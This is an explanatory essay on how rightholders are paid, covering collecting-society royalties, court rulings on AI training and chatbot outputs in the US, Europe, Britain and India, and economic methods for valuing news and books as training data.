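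Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, warned songwriters on the music industry site Hypebot that $424 million owed to unregistered writers would go to major publishers. The formula does favour large catalogues, and publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats at the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC). But $424 million is what the streaming services paid in 2021 for earlier years. The first payment will be much smaller, since less than $7 million remains from January 2021, according to BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties*. By February 2026 the MLC had also paid out about 58 per cent of $397 million in older unmatched royalties (The MLC, *February 2026 member newsletter*, 2026).

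No rule for unclaimed money is entirely fair. If the services could keep it, they would gain from poor records. Holding it indefinitely would help nobody. The law requires publishers that receive unclaimed money to pass at least half of it to their songwriters. The better remedy is to find more owners, and the MLC lets members search its list of unmatched recordings. But tracing people can cost more than they are owed. ALCS holds about £113,000 for authors it could not find, and it publishes the titles online so that those authors can claim the money.

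Disputes and bad records also delay payments elsewhere. At the end of 2025 PRS was holding £30 million because people disagreed about who owned songs, and £14.4 million because users had sent incorrect or incomplete reports. In 2025 CLA found £103,000 that it had received in 2017 and never paid out.

### Writers and publishers

In music, the split between writers and publishers is fairly settled. PRS pays them separately, usually half each, so a publisher cannot keep the writer's half to recover an advance. If no publisher claims a song within three years, PRS pays the whole amount to the song's writers.

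Text has no such standard. Of the money CLA paid to its four member societies in 2024–25, 56 per cent went to publishers through PLS and 36 per cent to writers through ALCS. Australia's Copyright Agency divides the income from its business licence into fixed pools, with 52 per cent going to newspaper and magazine publishers, 40 per cent to a pool for books, journals, magazines and websites, 7 per cent to an annual payment for writers and 1 per cent to one for artists (Copyright Agency, 2026). In France, the CFC (2025) pays press publishers and tells them to pass on the authors' share under whatever agreements they have made, so those agreements determine what journalists receive.

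For decades VG Wort, the German society for writers and publishers of text, gave publishers a fixed share of its levy income, up to half. Martin Vogel, an academic author, sued. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the money belonged to the authors unless they had assigned their claims to the publishers, and VG Wort had to ask publishers to return several years of payments.

Publishers argued that they had paid for the editing, production and sale of the books people were copying. Authors replied that the levy compensated the copyright holder, who in Germany is the author. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allowed member states to give publishers a share again. Germany did so in 2021, but guaranteed authors at least two-thirds unless the society's distribution rules set a different split.

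## What the law lets sources demand from AI companies

PRS can bill a concert hall because the hall would break the law if it staged PRS members' songs without a licence. A newspaper or novelist has the same leverage over an AI company only if the company needs permission to copy their work, or fears a court will decide that it did. As of early December 2026, neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on whether developers need permission to train a generative model. Lower courts have mostly let them train without it. Judges have been stricter with companies that copied from pirate sites or whose models repeat protected text to users.

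### Training and fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no rule written for AI training, so developers rely on fair use. To decide whether copying is fair, a judge weighs its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original.

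Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and compared the model to a reader who learns to write by studying other authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta could train its Llama models on thirteen authors' books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use so transformative that the authors needed decisive evidence of market harm, which they lacked.

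The judges disagreed about what could count as harm. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can write new ones in minutes, and these compete with the originals without copying a sentence. Chhabria thought such competition would often make unlicensed training illegal. Alsup thought the complaint was like objecting to schools that teach children to write well. So an author who can prove falling sales might win before one judge and lose before another.

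Both judges refused to count as harm the fees that authors could have charged for training. Chhabria considered the claim circular, because an author loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. In an October brief supporting the authors and publishers who are suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that a working market for training licences now exists, so losing sales in it is a real harm. The brief cites a 1994 case against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles. The appeals court for New York counted the lost licence fees, partly because Texaco could easily have bought a licence. That precedent binds Sidney Stein, the judge in the OpenAI case, but did not bind the Californian judges. Each new licensing deal strengthens the publishers' argument, which gives developers a reason to describe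 their deals as payment for something other than training.

The first American appeals court to consider AI training ruled for the source. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a search engine on questions that its contractors based on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are the short summaries that editors write above each judgment. On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair, because ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and aspired to compete directly with it.

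ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote, only passages from public judgments. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court looked past the training step to the finished product, which helped lawyers find relevant law just as Westlaw did. ROSS could also have written its questions from the ten million free judgments it already had, and the court did not accept convenience as an excuse for not doing so.

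The decision does not settle the chatbot cases. ROSS's system generated no text of its own, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. But a company that trains on newspapers to sell news summaries resembles ROSS much more closely than one that trains on novels to build a programming assistant. Lawyers expect to test almost immediately how far the reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

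In June 2026 the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal because they want an appeals court to consider generative models too. They pointed out that judges had already disagreed (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup held was fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of the files or bought the same books. Under his ruling, a developer may train on any book it can buy, and the author earns only the royalty on one copy.

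In the United States, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $150,000 for it without proving any loss. The settlement list in *Bartz* has about 482,000 books, so after the piracy ruling a jury could have ordered Anthropic to pay from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial.

That is about $3,100 for each listed book. The judge who approved the settlement set aside roughly $101.5 million for the lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, which leaves about $2,900 a book before other costs. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless their contract or a separate agreement sets different terms.

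The court granted final approval on 20 July 2026. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high (TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026)). Two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed over the fees (Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in November, claimants could expect the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, in the week of 23 November. The rest will follow when Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund. A special master, a neutral court-appointed expert, will settle disputes between authors and publishers over who owns what share.

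The payment compensates for past copying. It does not license Anthropic to train on these books in future, and authors can still sue over anything Claude writes. It covers only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, which excludes many foreign and self-published writers. People who post on forums or run small news sites have rarely registered anything. They can sue only after registering, and can then usually recover only their proven losses and the profits they can trace to the copying, which for a single post are close to nothing.

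Sources that had not registered their copyrights had hoped to use Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing an author's name and other copyright information from a work. Damages are at least $2,500 per violation, and most courts have not required registration. But in September 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a broad reading of the section. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that feared the broad reading would create new liability for programmers and internet users.

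Meta also still faces a piracy claim. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* say that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Meta replies that the uploading was part of the same fair use because BitTorrent works that way, according to Van der Sar in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. In effect, Meta is asking the court to excuse the distribution of whole books because its final purpose was training.

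### Europe's exception and its opt-out

European developers rely on a copyright exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns in large collections. Rightholders can reserve their rights, which they must do by machine-readable means for online material. A company then needs their permission to mine the work. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

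In principle, this gives a European source more power than an American one, since it can opt out and then charge, but the opt-out is hard to use. The law does not specify a format. Most websites use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors (crawlers) should avoid, but it was designed for search engines. Publishers have to name the crawlers they want to block, so they need to know which ones exist. The file also covers a website rather than a work, so a photographer who blocks crawlers on her own site has no control over the same picture on a client's site. Songwriters have the same problem with lyrics pages.

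A crawler can also ignore the file. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to reach pages whose owners had told them to stay away. Perplexity disputed this. Sources have few ways to check whether a company's crawlers obey the file. Opting out also does nothing about copies that a developer has already made.

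German courts have disagreed about what counts as a machine-readable opt-out. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had collected links to billions of pictures for training image models, after finding one of his pictures among them. The picture agency's website had forbidden automated copying in ordinary English. In 2024, the first court in Hamburg suggested that plain language might be enough if software existed that could detect it. The appeals court rejected this. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that the court required a reservation that machines can interpret, and that the photographer had not shown that machines could interpret the website's wording in 2021, when LAION made its copy. The same words might be a valid opt-out today, because language models can read them, but someone suing over an old copy may have to prove what software could do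 at the time.

The Hamburg appeals court did not decide whether the exception covers the training that came after the copying. The American think tank CEPA reports that European Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen has insisted that it does, while the European Parliament has been considering compulsory licences.

### Britain and India

Getty Images, a stock photography company, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image model trained partly on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that anyone had trained the model in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this because the model did not store any of the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that sometimes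 reproduced its watermark. A country with strict rules on training can therefore have little to enforce if developers train elsewhere.

In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while their case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026, in what *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. His provisional view was that the training fell within fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use. According to *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* (Thyagarajan), he also reasoned that nobody could afford to develop a language model if training required licences from many sources, and that an injunction would hurt Indian developers and millions of users. The cost argument is strong against thousands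 of separate licences but weaker against the single mandatory licence that an Indian government committee had proposed, because a developer would deal with only one body.

### Memorised lyrics

A Munich court disagreed with the High Court in London about what a model can contain. GEMA, the German music society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, after ChatGPT had reproduced much of the text in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA. It concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, since nothing else could explain such close repetition, and that this was a copy in the legal sense. It held that the data-mining exception did not apply, because the exception allows copying for analysis and the model had stored the lyrics themselves. The court also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output.

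The two decisions are partly compatible, because the London court had no evidence that Stable Diffusion stored Getty's pictures, while the Munich court could see the lyrics in the model's output. Models memorise mainly passages that appear many times in their training data, so memorisation gives leverage to the owners of hit songs and famous books but almost none to a blogger whose post appears once, even if the model learned something from it. Developers can also reduce their legal risk by removing duplicates before training and blocking long quotations afterwards.

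### Chatbot answers that replace an article

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, arose after Google's Gemini chatbot summarised a Hungarian publisher's story for a user. The story was about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The publisher, Like Company, sued under the press publishers' right and also alleged that Google had trained on its articles. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on the case on 3 November 2026, but the judges are free to reject his advice.

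He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a publication, the only use the press publishers' right covers. He also took the provisional view that developers may generally train on protected works under the data-mining exception. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) described the advice as a setback for the company, but his views on training mostly favoured Google.

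Grounding is different, in his view, because a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question is using it online. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises when he thinks this infringes the publisher's right:

- The chatbot gets to the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall.
- The answer repeats the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

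Anyone may repeat the facts in an article. If a newspaper reveals that a minister owns shares in a company she regulates, a chatbot may report this, but it may not follow the newspaper's account so closely that it takes the article's place. The provider is liable if such answers are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent them. For the separate right to make a publication available to the public, the repetition must also be systematic (Quintais, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company*, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026).

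Szpunar also thinks EU law can reach this use despite the limits on applying one territory's copyright law elsewhere. Getty's problem was that the training had happened in another country. A company with users in Europe cannot so easily avoid European rules on the answers it gives them.

*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a journal article, is less favourable to publishers than his analysis on both points. It argues that training is not copying at all, because a model encodes statistical patterns, and that short paraphrases fall outside the press publishers' right. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the Munich evidence, at least for texts that a model can recite. The Court has not yet ruled, and Hungarian courts have sent it two more cases on generative AI.

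In a Belgian case two weeks later, Szpunar advised that a service needs the publisher's permission to reuse an article already online, but that the right does not apply where publishers post their articles on a service themselves (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026)). If the Court agrees, that exception would undercut AGCOM's award to GEDI against Meta.

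### What each side can now threaten

Claims about outputs and grounding have done better so far than claims about training.

| Case | Training | Outputs or grounding |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, 2025) | Fair use, but keeping pirated books was not | Not at issue |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, 2025) | Fair use, for lack of evidence of harm | No substantial copying shown |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (US, 2026) | Not fair use by a direct competitor | System showed only public judgments |
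| *Getty v. Stability* (UK, 2025) | Claim dropped | Claim dropped, except on trademarks |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, 2025) | Memorised lyrics infringe | Reciting them infringes |
| *ANI v. OpenAI* (India, 2026) | Provisionally lawful | Injunction refused |
| *Like Company v. Google* (EU, advice only, 2026) | Generally lawful, provisionally | Can infringe if answers replace the article |

American courts have yet to decide whether grounding is fair use. In November 2025 a New York judge let publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* go ahead with a claim that the AI company Cohere's summaries of their articles were too close to the originals, but did not decide the claim itself.

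A registered book has value in negotiations over training because the law is unsettled. Suppose a developer can buy a book for $20, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the courts will eventually reject Alsup's view and award $30,000 for it, the maximum unless the infringement was wilful. That risk costs the developer $3,000 on average, so it should be willing to pay up to about that much for a licence. HarperCollins's $5,000 a book is of similar size. For an unregistered blog post with a provable loss of $20, the same one-in-ten risk costs only $2 on average, which is less than the cost of making an agreement. The $3,000 would fall towards the price of the book if the courts clearly ruled for developers, and rise a great deal if they clearly ruled against them.

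For grounding, the European rules that Szpunar proposes would give publishers something to sell, but would also limit what they could charge. Suppose that a chatbot earns €1 million a year from answers that closely retell one newspaper's articles, and would still earn €800,000 from answers that give only the facts. The newspaper could charge at most €200,000 a year, because above that the company would earn more by giving only the facts. The limit is lowest for the most important reporting, because newsrooms usually spend months finding the facts, which AI companies can use for free once they are published.

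A paywall gives a publisher more bargaining power because an AI company that can't lawfully fetch an article has to pay for access or do without it, unless another outlet has already repeated the story. But the publisher also loses readers and visits from search engines. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. This assumption is weakest for Google, since many publishers depend on its search engine for visits. Refusing a company that runs only a chatbot risks far fewer of those visits.

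## How to measure what a source is worth

A publisher that can refuse a developer still has to agree on a price with it, and their opening figures are usually far apart. The developer quotes the source's marginal value, which is what it would lose without that one source, while the sellers quote the collective value, which is what the developer would lose without every source of that kind. When sources resemble one another, the collective value can be many times the sum of the marginal values, so the two sides can disagree by millions even if both figures are correct.

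### Three archives and one buyer

Suppose a developer is considering three similar news archives. Any one would add $6 million to the developer's profits, any two would add $9 million, and all three would add $10 million. Each archive has a marginal value of $1 million, because that is what it adds when the developer already has the other two. The three marginal values add up to $3 million, while the collective value is $10 million.

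Ignoring the publishers' own costs, these figures lead to very different payments. If each publisher negotiates alone and splits its marginal value evenly with the developer, the developer pays each of the three $0.5 million, or $1.5 million in total. If the publishers negotiate together and split their collective value evenly with the developer, they get $5 million between them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, gives each source credit for more than its marginal value. It treats the sources as joining one at a time and credits each with what it adds on arrival. Because early arrivals add more, it takes the average over every possible order:

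| Order of joining | What archive A adds |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | $6 million |
| A, C, B | $6 million |
| B, A, C | $3 million |
| C, A, B | $3 million |
| B, C, A | $1 million |
| C, B, A | $1 million |
| Average | $3.33 million |

The general formula for source i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that can be made from the other sources, including the empty group. There are n sources in total and |S| in the group, and v(S) is what the group is worth to the buyer. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i. For archive A the formula gives (1/3 × 6) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/3 × 1), which is again $3.33 million.

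The three archives' Shapley values add up to $10 million. The formula is therefore useful for dividing a sum that a buyer has already paid, but a developer that paid each archive its Shapley value would keep nothing. If the developer is counted as a fourth participant, an archive that joins before the developer adds nothing, because there is nobody to use it. Averaged over the 24 possible orders of joining, each archive gets $1.25 million and the developer keeps $6.25 million.

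| How the parties set the price | Each archive | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Separate deals that split the marginal value | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| Shapley value, counting the developer | $1.25m | $3.75m |
| One joint deal that splits the collective value | $1.67m | $5m |
| Shapley value among the archives alone | $3.33m | $10m |

The Shapley value also rewards copying. Suppose a fourth website republishes all of archive C. It gives the developer nothing that C doesn't, but it comes before C in half the possible orders. The copy and archive C would each receive $2.08 million, so C would lose more than a third of its share. A and B would also fall to $2.92 million each. Anyone who paid sources this way would need to find the copies before calculating the shares.

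### What news is worth to Google

Each of these measures depends on what the buyer would earn with and without the sources. Researchers outside the platforms don't know this, so the largest estimates of what platforms owe publishers are based on how much people use or want news.

Johann, Drazilova and colleagues at FehrAdvice, a Zurich consultancy, made such an estimate in *The value of journalistic content for the Google search engine in Switzerland* (2023), which the Swiss publishers' association commissioned. They showed 1,573 people realistic Google results on a topic then in the news, such as the crisis at Credit Suisse. Half saw the normal results, and the other half saw a version with media sites removed and lower-ranked results filling the gaps.

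News improved the results a little. With it, 73 per cent of people found an answer, compared with 67 per cent without it, and average satisfaction was 4.1 out of 5 instead of 3.9. When the researchers asked people to choose between the two versions, 70 per cent preferred the one with news. The researchers then used that 70 per cent to work out a payment:

| Step | CHF million a year |
|---|---|
| Search advertising in Switzerland | 1,100 |
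| Google's share, 90.8% | 999 |
| Searches for information, 55% | 549 |
| People who prefer results with news, 70% | 385 |
| Publishers' share, 40% | 154 |

Using the lowest and highest plausible figures at each step, they put the payment between CHF 99 million and CHF 233 million.

Most of the result depends on the third and fourth steps. Information searches include far more than news, and the study's own example is a search for a recipe. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, objected that the 55 per cent is very hard to reconcile with Google's figure for news searches, which is below 2 per cent of the total. *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts* (Maher, 2025) reports that the research firm Datos put news at 2.4 per cent of American searches. If news searches were 2.4 per cent of Swiss searches and earned as much as the average search,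 the same 40 per cent share would come to about CHF 10 million.

The fourth step treats a preference as a decision to stop using Google. The study also asked people how they would look for information next time, and those who had seen Google without news were 8 per cent less likely to say they would use Google again. Using 8 per cent instead of 70 reduces the payment to about CHF 18 million.

The publishers' 40 per cent is based on AdSense, Google's programme for placing advertisements on other people's websites. Google keeps between 32 and 49 per cent of AdSense revenue and passes on the rest. For search, the researchers reversed the split and gave publishers the smaller share, because Google contributes more to a search page than to someone else's website.

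### The American estimate

The Swiss survey also supports the best-known American figure. *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Google and Facebook owe American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, partly funded the work of Patrick Holder and Haris Tabakovic, economists at the consultancy Brattle Group. Their academic co-authors, Haaris Mateen and Anya Schiffrin, received no funding for it.

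For Google, they started from nearly $60 billion a year in US search advertising revenue. They attributed half of it to information searches and, using the Swiss figure, 70 per cent of that half to news. That gives about $21 billion, half of which they allocated to publishers. Their estimate for Google therefore does not independently confirm the Swiss one.

For Facebook, they used a survey in which Americans reported where they got their news and how long they spent on the site. It implied that news took up 13.2 per cent of their time there. The calculation has four steps:

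1. Meta earned about $53 billion from advertising to users in the United States and Canada in 2022.
2. Facebook accounted for 59 per cent of that, and American users for 94 per cent of Facebook's part, which leaves about $29 billion.
3. News, at 13.2 per cent, accounts for about $3.9 billion.
4. Half of that is the $1.9 billion that Facebook would owe.

The 13.2 per cent is uncertain. Holder and colleagues mention a Canadian analysis in which news made up 5.3 per cent of interactions with posts, while Meta says news makes up less than 3 per cent of Canadian feeds. At 3 per cent, the same method gives less than half a billion dollars.

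Holder and colleagues justify the even split with bargaining theory, which often predicts one. But in that theory the parties split only the gain from reaching an agreement, whereas Holder and colleagues divide all the revenue that accompanies news. Someone who comes to Google for the headlines may also search for a hotel, and would probably still do so if the headlines disappeared. Holder and colleagues also call news a "must-have" and assume that Facebook would pay for it rather than drop it, although Meta had been blocking news in Canada for more than three months when they published in November 2023.

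They also say that payments should be reduced by what publishers already gain from the platforms' readers, but they subtracted nothing because they had no reliable way to measure this gain in the United States. They thought the ideal method would be an experiment that removed news for a random group of users and compared the platform's profits from them with its profits from everyone else. They considered this impractical, partly because advertisers would have to choose between two versions of the platform.

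### Google's experiment

Google ran and funded such an experiment a year later, and its economics director described the results in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025). From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google removed 13,409 news sites from Search, Google News and Discover, a feed of suggested articles, for 1 per cent of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. It compared these users with another 1 per cent who saw the normal results. The sites were those that did, or might, qualify for the press publishers' right.

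The figures below compare the two groups over the last four weeks. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% (−0.97 to −0.58) | +0.02% (−0.48 to +0.52) |
| Discover | −5.47% (−5.77 to −5.16) | −2.03% (−3.16 to −0.91) |
| Google News | +1.54% (−0.55 to +3.62) | Carries no advertising |
| All Google services measured | Not reported | −0.03% (−0.49 to +0.43) |

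People used Google slightly less, but Google earned about the same, probably because the lost visits were mostly searches that carried no advertisements. Discover's revenue fell, but it makes up little of Google's total revenue.

This result is difficult for publishers because Google removed all the eligible sites together. A publisher with a low marginal value can argue that the press as a whole is worth more, but here the European press as a whole was missing. News sites from outside the European Economic Area stayed, and one of them, the Argentine site Infobae, was among the five sites that gained the most clicks.

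Publishers and their advisers told Maher the design was flawed. Google did not inform the users, so they had no reason to try another search engine. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who is suing Google on behalf of British publishers, said the lack of switching after ten weeks only confirmed Google's monopoly. David Buttle, a media consultant, considered a loss of nearly 1 per cent of users fairly significant for a company whose market share had hardly moved in 15 years. He also argued that Google profits from the data it collects about users as well as from advertisements beside search results.

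Google partly addressed that last point by measuring its display advertising, including on YouTube and other companies' websites, where data about users helps it choose which advertisements to show. It found no significant change. The point about secrecy is stronger. If Google dropped news openly, Microsoft could advertise that Bing still had it, and an experiment that hid news from one user in a hundred could not measure how many people would switch. Some of the losses were also still growing when the experiment ended, because the number of Discover users was falling.

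Some critics didn't believe Google's numbers. According to an August 2025 update to Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, an outside firm, Coalfire, confirmed that Google had set up and run the experiment and done the calculations accurately. This check answers doubts about the arithmetic but not about the experiment's design.

FehrAdvice replied with *Removing Journalism from Google Is Not Neutral* (2025), which estimated a fair payment for the same eight countries at between €766 million and €1.17 billion a year, out of Google's search revenue there of about €6.2 billion. It argued that habit and Google's market power hide the damage from removing news at first, but that users gradually lose trust in the search engine.

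That may happen, but FehrAdvice has measured it only with screenshots. The worst short-term result within the experiment's confidence interval, a 0.48 per cent fall in search revenue, would cost Google about €30 million a year in those countries. If revenue eventually fell by the same percentage as the number of users, the loss would be about €48 million, one-sixteenth of FehrAdvice's lower figure. The larger claims would be right only if news mattered far more in the long run than it did over ten weeks.

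Google still pays many European publishers. Liu reports agreements covering more than 4,400 publications in 24 EU countries. According to Google's *Providing more data about news results in the EU*, the company bases the payments on how often a site appears and how much advertising revenue Google earns on pages that also show news previews. Because Article 15 gives publishers a right over those previews, the payments also reflect a legal duty that the experiment could not measure.

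News probably matters more to a chatbot answering questions about current events. fög (2025), a research centre at the University of Zurich, tested ChatGPT and Perplexity with 1,176 prompts about the news in French and German. Journalistic media supplied 73.2 per cent of the sources that ChatGPT cited. This share measures use, like the time people spend on news on Facebook, and doesn't show how good the answers would be without those sources. But for questions about yesterday's events, the press as a whole has few substitutes, although any one newspaper often has several.

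### Tracing a model's ability to its sources

A search engine keeps a record of the sites it shows, so Google could remove some and measure the difference. A trained model keeps no such record. Measuring a work's marginal value directly requires training the model again without that work and comparing the two versions, which researchers call leave-one-out valuation. For a single article, the difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs, and a full run for a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

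Data Shapley applies Shapley's formula to training data. It is fairer to sources that resemble one another, but it needs a trained model for every combination of sources. Three sources have eight combinations, including the empty one, and 20 sources have more than a million. Researchers can instead sample at random from the orders in which sources could be added, but each order still requires more training.

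Influence functions avoid retraining. Every passage in the training data pushes the model's parameters in some direction, which mathematicians call a gradient. The method compares the direction in which a training passage pushes with the direction that would improve a particular answer. The closer they agree, the more credit the passage gets. For a training passage z and a test answer t, the formula is:

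influence of z on t = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient changes as each parameter changes. A negative result means that giving the passage more weight would reduce the error in the answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

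Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues caution in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) that influence functions can be inaccurate for language models, because a lower prediction error does not always mean better performance on a task. Influence scores also estimate the effect of a small change in the weight of one passage, so they have the same problem as marginal value. If two newspapers print the same agency report, each copy may get almost no credit, even if the model would not have known the story had both been left out of its training data.

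None of these methods is yet a sound basis for paying authors work by work. Testing a whole class of works is more practical because it takes only a few training runs. Fan and colleagues also used a version that takes less compute, in which they continued training a partly trained model with and without the class.

### Removing a class of works

Norway's culture ministry asked the country's National Library to measure what copyrighted text adds to a Norwegian language model, to help design a compensation scheme for authors. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each, with rightholders' consent, for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The base dataset had 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, older books and other text. The extended dataset had 82 billion words, adding publishers' books and newspapers, and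 more foreign text to keep the balance of languages.

The researchers scored the models on 28 tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions about Norway. For the narrower categories, they trained the base model further on each kind of text.

| Text added to the base dataset | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Everything in the extended dataset | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
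| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Original Norwegian books and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

The gains overlap, as they did for the three archives. Newspapers added 6.37 per cent on their own and non-fiction books 3.22 per cent, but together they added only 6.52. A buyer that already had the newspapers would value the books at 0.15 percentage points, while the books' publishers could point to 3.22. The Shapley value gives the books 1.69 points, the average of those two figures, and the newspapers the remaining 4.83.

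Paying anyone directly from these figures would be a mistake. The narrower models had extra training that the base model lacked, which may explain part of their gains. The tests also suit some kinds of text better than others. Fiction lowered the average score, so a novelist whose payment depended on it would receive nothing, even though fiction made the model's writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues say that they need better tests of creative writing.

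When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the copyrighted text made very little difference. Mistral may already have learned most of what the Norwegian books and newspapers could add. Its developer has not disclosed the training data, which may also have included similar copyrighted text. In that case, the comparison understates what such text is worth.

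Some rightholders reacted to the results by objecting to the library publishing models trained on newspapers it held under older agreements. Their objection provided another test, because the library removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the base dataset and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones.

Fan and colleagues tested how website opt-outs affect model performance. They started with an English dataset and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8 per cent of the data. They then removed 1,158 news publishers' sites, another 4 per cent. Models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 42.5 per cent on ten general tests when trained on all the data, 42.8 per cent without the opted-out sites, and 42.6 per cent without the news sites as well.

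The researchers attribute this mainly to republishing. When they removed the *New York Times* site, the number of documents sharing a long passage with it fell by only about a quarter, so a newspaper that opts out cannot easily withdraw its reporting. But these models are too small to settle the question. On one test with five possible answers to each question, they scored about 20 per cent with or without the removed sites, no better than guessing. Without those sites, they did become worse at using facts from tables and lists and at resisting false statements, and removing major publishers lowered performance in biomedical research.

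Evidence from full-size models is less direct, because outsiders can't retrain them. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer compiled for AI training. They hid a character's name in short passages from 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and asked several companies' models to fill it in. Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because popular or easy books might be more likely to be included. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on differences between publication years, since Books3 has far more books from some years than others for reasons that have little to do with the books themselves.

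Including a book in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's models, and by 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models. It had no effect on the smaller Llama model. The gains were larger for less popular books, probably because the web has fewer summaries and quotations of them that could teach a model the same names. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that writers of unusual works should have more bargaining power.

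In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag disagrees with their use of the word "performance" because earlier researchers used the same test to detect memorisation. A model that remembers a minor character's name is not necessarily better at summarising a contract. He is right that the result does not show what books add to a model's general ability, but it does show that the largest models pick up the content of individual books, which has some value to a user who asks about one of them.

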